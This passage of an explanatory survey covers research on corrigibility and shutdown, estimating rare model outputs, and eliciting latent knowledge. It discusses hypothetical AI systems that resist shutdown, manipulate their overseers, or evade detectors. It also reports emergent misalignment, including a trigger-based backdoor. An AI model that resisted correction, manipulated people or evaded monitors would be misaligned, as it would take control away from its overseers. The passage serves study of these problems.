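In these calculations, e is the robot's estimate of how often the person errs. Suppose she actually errs 5 percent of the time but the robot estimates 50 percent. Deferring would be worth 5.5, but the robot calculates 1, which is less than the 2 it expects from acting, so it ignores her. The designers have to supply the model of human error because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the robot can't infer it from behaviour alone.

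*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot that is wrong about what the person could want. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one, which is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case holds. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she advises. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so her gains in the other cases can't make up for this loss.

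A button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty robot is sure that carrying on is worth at least 2, so the person's instruction can't change its choice. The robot is uncertain about her wishes, but none of the possibilities it considers is correct. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, she can ask for the safe action and then for shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work.

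Carey argues that designers cannot fix this by making the robot uncertain about more things, including their own programming. In Carey's view, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can do exact probability calculations over all possible worlds and values. Because people need a shutdown button for cases in which other assurances have failed, Carey wants the button's guarantee to rest on one small module that engineers can verify, not on the robot's entire picture of human values being correct. That standard seems right, although nobody has shown how such a module would control a system capable of working around it.

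### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey later worked with Tom Everitt of DeepMind on a definition based on what a system does rather than its incentives. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. Obedience requires that if the person asks the agent to shut down, it and anything it has built shut down with probability 1. Vigilance requires the agent to ensure that she asks whenever, given what she knows, she would expect shutdown to be better than letting it continue. Caution requires that the expected value of U after shutdown is never below zero, where U is what an outcome is really worth to her and zero is a neutral outcome. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's power supply so that switching the agent off would kill patients.

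They proved from these conditions that the agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever shutdown would be better, the person asks for it and the agent obeys. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. So on average the person does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least zero.

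The definition also distinguishes being in control from getting what one wants. A chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would have given, work out what she really wants, and then do the opposite of what she says. She would get the right outcome, but if she cares about being able to direct the chatbot, it would have failed her. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. An agent with this property would leave the person no worse off than if it had been shut down, even if her values changed, provided the change didn't make her less vigilant.

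This is the clearest account of what a shutdown button is for, but it doesn't show how to build one. Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt point out that developers who had that function could simply build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for correction. Requiring vigilance with probability 1 is also very strict. They compared utility indifference, causal indifference and assistance games by this standard and found that each met it only under strong assumptions, such as that an indifferent agent leaves the person well enough informed to be vigilant.

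The definition also permits some manipulation that Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure helped them more than the manipulation harmed them, they would have no reason to ask for shutdown, and the agent would satisfy the definition.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what preferences an agent would need to have to leave a shutdown button alone. As Thorstad sets out the argument, the agent can try to prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it itself. Suppose the probability of shutdown under these choices is 10, 50 and 90 percent, respectively.

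Thornley made six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers. Shifting probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it. It plans by working backwards from its later choices. It cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of what follows.

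He proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and that it will press the button if it has the opposite preference. In the example, preventing the press gives the agent a 90 percent chance of the outcome it prefers, while leaving the button alone gives it a 50 percent chance.

An agent that meets these assumptions can therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. If it merely considers them exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would create a preference. But an agent can also have a gap in its preferences that a slight improvement doesn't close, like the student who couldn't rank medicine against music even after someone added $100 to the medical salary. Thornley proposes building agents with such gaps, so that they have preferences only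 between histories of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect five coins than four in a run of ten steps, but it has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of a hundred. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this approach, unlike the off-switch game, would need no uncertainty about goals.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on small agents that moved around a grid and collected coins. Some squares contained a button that made the game last longer. The training reward encouraged an agent to vary the length of its games and to collect as many coins as it could in each. The researchers measured neutrality by the Shannon entropy of the game lengths. With two possible lengths, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the agent chooses each half the time. They measured usefulness by dividing the coins an agent collected by the most possible in a game of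 that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and a hundred in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets a hundred. A neutral agent extends it half the time, so it averages 50.5, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score because it did as well as possible for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. An agent that extends the game half the time has no bias towards a longer one, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would obey an instruction to stop, because nobody in the game gives one.

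Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes the dangerous case. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Or it might care about following requests, in which case Thornley's last assumption would be false. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction. But a safety plan based on this idea would rely on the agent caring about people's wishes and interpreting the request correctly, and Carey's faulty robot failed to interpret it correctly.

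### Ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores and ranks them. The highest-ranked score rewards waiting for a person's approval. Below it, in order, are scores for keeping the off switch working, for telling the truth, for avoiding actions that close off other options, and for doing the task. The agent maximises

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

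with the weights α far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation of the safety scores.

Nayebi proved that the best policy in a single round of the off-switch game is to wait for approval, leave the switch working, say only true things, and then do the task as well as these rules allow. This holds however often the person errs, because the agent earns points for waiting itself, not for what it learns by waiting. Nayebi's approach also avoids an odd effect that Garber and colleagues found in the ordinary game in 2025, where giving the person more information can make the agent less likely to wait.

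This kind of corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a person can approve a harmful plan. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to add Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition and a version of caution. The five scores still add up to a single number, so the protection depends on what they reward and on nobody overwriting them. Nayebi also proved that no general test can determine whether an altered agent will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

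Nayebi extended the result to many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned with small errors. The set-up builds in corrigible successors by having every system the agent creates inherit the same five scores. The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But its conditions are much narrower than they look, because they can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward in the next round counts less than a ninth as much as one now. The theorem requires a safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, but the margin is at most α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄.

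An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead, but the worry about resistance is about agents that do. The limit also quickly becomes useless as the number of rounds grows. With γ at 1/20 and ten rounds, it multiplies the measure of the agent's errors by more than 500 billion. Nayebi's single-round theorem is a real guarantee, but the multi-round version doesn't yet cover a system that carries out a plan over many steps.

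Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning that produces accurate scores for obedience, honesty and the rest. This understates the work, because the scores themselves depend on the notions that were hard to define at the start. The truthfulness score, for instance, requires every sentence to be true, but an agent can mislead an operator by choosing which true sentences to say.

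### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, warns in *0. CAST* that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead propose training a model whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it.

Harms argues that any other goal can give a system a reason to resist correction. A system that also aims to make the world better has such a reason whenever it expects a correction to make the world worse. If its only goal is to be correctable, it cures diseases because the people in charge ask it to, and it has no reason to resist when they change their minds. Harms also thinks that obedience, openness and caution all follow from one fairly simple concept, which a model could learn more easily than the whole of human values.

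The objection to mixing goals is weaker against a strict ranking like Nayebi's, in which the task can't outweigh obedience. It applies better to current practice, where developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and obedient all at once and can't be certain which goal will prevail in a conflict. Harms's own proposal also depends on the word "empower", which is hard to define. A system trying to empower people might give them abilities they didn't ask for, or resist a change that it calculated would leave them with less control.

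No theorem here is comparable to the others. Harms has offered a formal measure, but he called it "faux corrigibility" and has since written about flaws in the approach. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed, and Harms was looking for collaborators to run some. He doesn't present the plan as safe. He thinks it would be prudent to stop developing more capable systems, and he offers this approach to developers who go ahead anyway.

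Whether this approach could work depends partly on what happens when training produces a system that is only approximately corrigible. Paul Christiano has argued that such a system would help people correct its remaining faults, so small errors would shrink. *The Veto Variable* conjectures instead that systems will by default settle on goals and then resist changes to them, but notes that no result so far shows which view is right.

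### One problem or several

Anyone who wants to guarantee correction can now choose from several well-defined problems. A mathematician can check whether a utility function meets the conditions of the button model, whether a robot defers in the off-switch game, or whether an agent's preferences have the gaps that Thornley describes. But these are different problems, because they require different behavior from a correct solution. Soares and colleagues forbid the agent to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this condition, since people might want an agent to encourage shutdown if it was about to cause a catastrophe. A robot that solves the off-switch game will overrule a person it considers unreliable, which Carey would count as a failure.

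They also leave open what shutting down means. If an agent is constructing a building, stopping every machine immediately could injure people nearby, while making the site safe might require parts of the agent to keep running for days. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows an agent to resist for a while, as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt's definition would not allow this.

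Changing a system is a further problem that most of this work does not address. Carey and Everitt concentrate on shutdown partly because a system that has stopped is unlikely to resist other corrections. This focus is reasonable if people can do without the system while it is stopped. If they want it to keep running with a different goal, new incentives arise. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that an agent whose goals people can change may have a reason to manipulate them into changes that make a high score easier to reach.

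Of the demands made in 2015, the one that an agent not manipulate people has proved hardest to state. Indifference methods remove one motive for manipulation. Carey and Everitt define only the manipulation that affects shutdown, and they do so in terms of the person's true utility. Nayebi replaces the demand with a requirement to tell the truth. None of these yet captures the original demand faithfully. Until someone finds a definition that does, a proof that an agent will shut down when the button is pressed does not show that the people in charge will know when to press it.

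## Unanticipated behaviour: how to estimate what a system will do in cases nobody tested

People in charge of a shutdown button need some warning of what the system might do, including in situations that nobody tested. This requirement is hard even to state, because a list of behaviours to check can include only those that someone has already thought of.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has replaced this demand with two narrower tasks. The first is to estimate how often a system will produce a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to show up in tests. The second is to notice when a system produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Researchers can now state the first task exactly, but not the second.

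### Surprise as a small probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task about rare outputs *low probability estimation*. It starts from a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that gives 1 if an output has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to estimate efficiently

p = P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D.

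Anyone can estimate p by sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Ten thousand runs are plenty if p is 1 percent. If p is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20), the behaviour will almost certainly not occur in any of them, and the tester can't tell which value is correct. The difference matters to a company that answers a billion requests a day, because it would see the behaviour about every ten days if p is 10^(−10) and practically never if p is 10^(−20).

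Rare inputs can also become common. People who want to break a model's safety training search for them, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could receive inputs that trigger bad behaviour as soon as people start using it. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing D broadly enough to give a nonzero probability to any input the model could receive in use.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's internals could help estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling. For example, a detector might flag an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find a single case. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability with about a million runs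 and multiply the three to get 10^(−18). ARC hopes to train models to lower such an estimate before a catastrophe has occurred even in testing.

ARC relies on the network having structure that can be explained in a form an algorithm can use. It doesn't expect people to understand that structure, and the explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

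ARC thinks it does, drawing on the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians often believe unproved statements. If 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, they would be sure there was an explanation. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

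The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates the idea for circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, called gates, that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if each gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so that one could run the circuit backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

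When n is 10, the circuit works on strings of 30 bits. An input that ends in ten zeros has 20 other bits, so there are 2^20 such inputs, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as a random shuffle would, each of these has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. One would expect about a thousand hits. The chance of none is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

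which is a decimal point followed by more than 440 zeros.

Some circuits have P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that explains why, and that this structure can be described briefly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes a circuit and an "advice string" as input. V must accept every circuit with P when given some advice string of polynomial length, and must reject 99 percent of random reversible circuits whatever the advice string.

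The advice can fall short of a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack P. For example, some circuits leave the first ten bits alone and scramble the other 20. Only 1,024 different cases matter for these circuits, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating P, so about 37 percent of the circuits have P. V must accept all of those, and if their only visible structure is the ten untouched bits, it will accept the other 63 percent too. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny share of the total. If the conjecture's figure were 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

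ARC arrived at this version after two others failed. The first used circuits that output a single bit, and the coincidence was that the output is 1 for every input. But random circuits of some natural kinds nearly always give the same output whatever the input, so there was no coincidence to explain. A trivial verifier could also succeed without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. The second version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling can't easily find an all-zero output when n is large, so the trivial verifier no longer worked, but the random circuits could still be nearly constant. ARC then switched to reversible circuits, which can't be constant because they give a different output for every input.

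ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. If the conjecture fails only for a trivial reason, ARC would revise it again instead. Safety research groups rarely name a mathematical result that would change their plans.

A positive answer could be harder to recognise. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Someone might therefore find a verifier that works and never be able to prove that it does. The conjecture's terms are fixed, but there may be no test that confirms a correct solution, which McCarthy's definition requires. AISI is looking for a proof but may have to accept a verifier that nobody has managed to fool.

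### Which neural networks the question makes sense for

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when one can ask the same question about a neural network with random weights, because reversible circuits differ from neural networks in many ways. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set makes all the network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

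Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies an *activation function* to the total. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, in very wide networks with suitable settings, the outputs for different inputs approach independence as layers are added if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

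ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative totals with zero, fails this condition because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input, the fault that spoiled ARC's earlier circuits. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU fixes this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches 0. The result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

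This establishes where the question is worth asking but doesn't answer it. Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that when a random network has the unlikely property, the cause will usually be some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He still likes the question, because either answer would show something about how much people can learn from a network's weights.

### Matching random sampling

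The conjecture concerns whether explanations exist. ARC has since concentrated on a claim about how well an algorithm could use them, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. The principle says that for every network architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, provided it gets a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own list of weights. With N = 1/ε², the requirement is

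(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance.

In this version, the explanation could just state the true average. ARC's full version prevents this by having the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network and averaging the error over all the questions, because a short explanation can't contain every answer.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post in which one of its researchers gives his own view of the agenda, illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do. A sampler would answer 60 percent. A mechanistic estimator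 starts at 50 percent, based on a reason to expect an even split. It uses the actual results for the 100 checked numbers and keeps 50 percent for the rest, so its answer rises by about a millionth of a percentage point. A larger change would require a structural reason why even counts are more common.

The cases people examine may be a poor guide to a model's unanticipated behaviour, because training adjusts the model until it does well in those cases. ARC is still willing to use samples to learn what users ask for, since nothing has optimised the users to look safe.

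ARC has strong opinions about which estimators are mechanistic but no formal definition. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to work without one. A sampler's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its errors add up to a finite total. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then look for good estimators by searching for ones with a finite total, which is a purely formal property.

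They found estimators that achieve this for several problems. After about six months, just before they were due to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture. They checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and concluded that their main conjecture is very likely false. The formal property was already a poor substitute for "mechanistic", because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than chance would, often have it without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which it doesn't contradict. That is reasonable, but the principle still depends on the term "mechanistic", which remains undefined.

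### A contest on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of units, without running them.

The first layer shows how this is possible. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, a unit with weights of 3 and 4 receives a normally distributed total with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After ReLU, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers the totals are no longer exactly normal, so ARC's method also passes along cumulants, which are further statistics about the shape of their distribution. For wide networks this is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations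 of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

The method for networks breaks down as they get deeper. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest on the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the method, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). In the opening round, contestants submitted an algorithm that takes the weights of a random network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and estimates each unit's average output. Algorithms are scored by mean squared error, with a limit on how much arithmetic they can do. Sampling is allowed, but ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid it, so the contest also tests that prediction.

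Anyone can compute the scores, but ARC warned that a program could cheat by tampering with the count of its own arithmetic operations. In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, AIcrowd promised to re-evaluate every entry if the counting method changed substantially. The early leaderboard was therefore provisional and did not yet show whether mechanistic methods win.

A winning algorithm would still not apply to a trained model, because the model's weights are far from random. ARC hopes to adapt its estimates at each step of training by recording new structure as it forms. Finding that structure in the finished weights might be impossible, since most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC acknowledges in its agenda post that it doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type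 we fully understand", and says it would be "a huge red flag" if it kept failing to find one.

### Estimating rare outputs in language models

Other work estimates the probabilities of rare outputs in trained models without needing this theory first. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

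Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if an input that triggers the event has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn under D and a one-in-ten chance under the new distribution, each draw of it counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. One method raised the probability of each helpful token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination.

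The remaining methods used the model's internal numbers and didn't need to find a triggering input. One method split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It could then pair any of its 65,536 samples of one part with any sample of the other, giving about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

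Wu and Hilton penalized an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high, which makes sense when an underestimate could hide a danger. The two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombined internal states. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

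Despite this result, Wu and Hilton thought methods based on internal states were worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the event. They gave the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256 bits of output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

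*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates zero. Recombining internal states tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For instance, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before.

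### Forecasting from a small test

People worry about harmful behaviour, not single tokens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied harmful answers. They tried to predict from a few hundred test queries how bad the worst of many thousands would be. A model that refuses a query nearly every time may still have a small chance of complying. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

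They found that the highest elicitation probabilities usually grow in a regular way with the number of queries. They gave each query with elicitation probability p a score of −log(−log p), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance, the exponent has halved. The method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the chance would be one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in ten for the worst of 100,000.

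The main experiment used 100,000 machine-written queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

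The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one query would get a harmful answer, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to get one. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. In another experiment, they gave a model up to 100,000 descriptions of its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average.

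*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts from estimates of each query's risk. All such forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries adapt to the model. They also note that they checked their method only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The published results support using the method to warn of known dangers, but they don't show that it would work for billions of queries from people who learn from one another.

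### Events nobody has described

Each of these estimates needs a test C for the event, so someone has to describe the event first. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising behaviour that such estimates would have missed because of this requirement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, with answers that included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

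The misaligned answers were hard to anticipate because someone testing a model fine-tuned on bad code would naturally test its code. A better estimator wouldn't have helped, since a handful of samples is enough to reveal a behaviour that appears in a fifth of answers. In a further experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and its misaligned answers also appeared only with the trigger. To find them, a tester would have needed both a reason to ask about other subjects and a way to detect behaviour that depended on an unknown trigger.

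A broader test and a broader range of inputs would catch more unanticipated behaviour. Instead of checking for a specific act, C could be a second AI system that reads each output and reports whether a careful person would find it alarming. Wu and Hilton note that even "writes buggy code" becomes a formal event if a fixed model judges the code. A test like this, applied to ordinary questions, could have caught emergent misalignment without anyone predicting it. Low probability estimation could in principle have caught the hidden version too, if the input distribution were wide enough to include the trigger.

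Most of the difficulty would then lie in the test, which must recognise harms that its designers never thought of and ignore the many odd outputs that do no harm. ARC points out that a model more capable than the detector could learn to evade it. Preventing that requires a way to extract the information the model has about its own output, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's name for noticing when something happens for abnormal reasons, might avoid the need to describe the event. When the cleaning robot sweeps dirt under a rug, the camera shows the same clear picture as after a proper cleaning, but for a different reason. An algorithm with an explanation of the robot's usual success could check whether that explanation still applied and raise an alarm if it didn't, even if nobody had anticipated this failure. But according to ARC's agenda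 post, nobody has stated this idea as a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The post's author can't say how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

A definition would have to separate dangerous causes from harmless new ones, because almost every input differs somehow from those in training. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as normal. If the model that Betley and colleagues trained writes insecure code because it has learned to act maliciously, its harmful advice comes from the same cause. A detector that treated the fine-tuning examples as normal would then not flag the advice.

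## Honesty: how to tell whether a system reports what it knows

People could foresee much more of what a model will do if it reliably told them what it knew. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC explained why it is hard to train a model to do this. They assumed that a system already has the information people need, and asked how to get it out. Another proposal, debate, has two systems argue in front of a judge and rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best strategy.

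### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. Another part searches for actions that lead to a video the owners like. But a thief could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the owners would notice nothing. Because the predictor needs a detailed model of the vault to forecast the video, it may well represent the theft somewhere in its internal numbers, but nobody can read those numbers directly.

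The owners therefore train a *reporter*, a network that takes the predictor's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owners most need a reporter.

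Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help, and mistakes in the answers make the problem worse. Suppose the owners label 10,000 cases and a screen fools them in 50. The direct translator then agrees with 99.5 percent of the labels and the human simulator with all of them, so training favours the simulator. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity when they tried to infer people's wishes from behaviour. The vault is a cleaner case, because the diamond's location is a plain fact.

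### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano, Cotra and Xu used a kind of game between a builder and a breaker, without defining "what the predictor knows" mathematically. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible world in which that method produces a human simulator, explaining how the predictor works there and why training would produce the wrong reporter. The world doesn't have to be likely, as long as nobody can rule it out. The builder then tries again.

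For example, the builder might propose choosing the simplest reporter that fits the data, since a simulator must contain a model of a whole person. The breaker replies that the predictor might describe the vault in concepts that people don't have. A direct translator would then need an enormous dictionary, while a simulator could reuse the predictor's existing model of people. If the builder proposes having other AI systems help the owners label harder cases, the breaker describes tampering that fools the owners even with this help. The reporter could then learn to simulate people who have AI help.

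This method lets researchers recognise failure even when nobody can formally define success. But unlike the test McCarthy required, it can only reject wrong solutions, not confirm a right one. A proposal may survive only because the breaker failed to think of a counterexample. The counterexamples are also stories, so people can disagree about whether a given story is possible.

Insisting on the worst case is controversial too, since a method might fail in the breaker's world yet work on every network anyone builds. ARC preferred the strict standard because a method that works only if networks happen to develop in a convenient way could stop working as they became more capable, without the vault's owners noticing.

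In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, awarding 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each and giving smaller awards to 24 others. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC found that a few counterexamples ruled out whole groups of entries. It then turned to the mechanistic explanations and anomaly detection described earlier.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for knowledge inside language models by searching their internal numbers for a pattern that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Nobody has to label statements as true, so mistaken labels can't mislead the search. But a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, and the method often found what Alice thought. This result, from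 a real network, is close to the human simulator.

Results are better when researchers have reliable labels. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They fitted simple formulas, called probes, to the models' internal numbers. On a standard measure of accuracy, the best method closed 89 percent of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful answers, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. This shows that a network can hold a correct answer in a readable form while giving a wrong one. But the researchers knew all the correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would work on questions that nobody can check.

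### A game for two debaters

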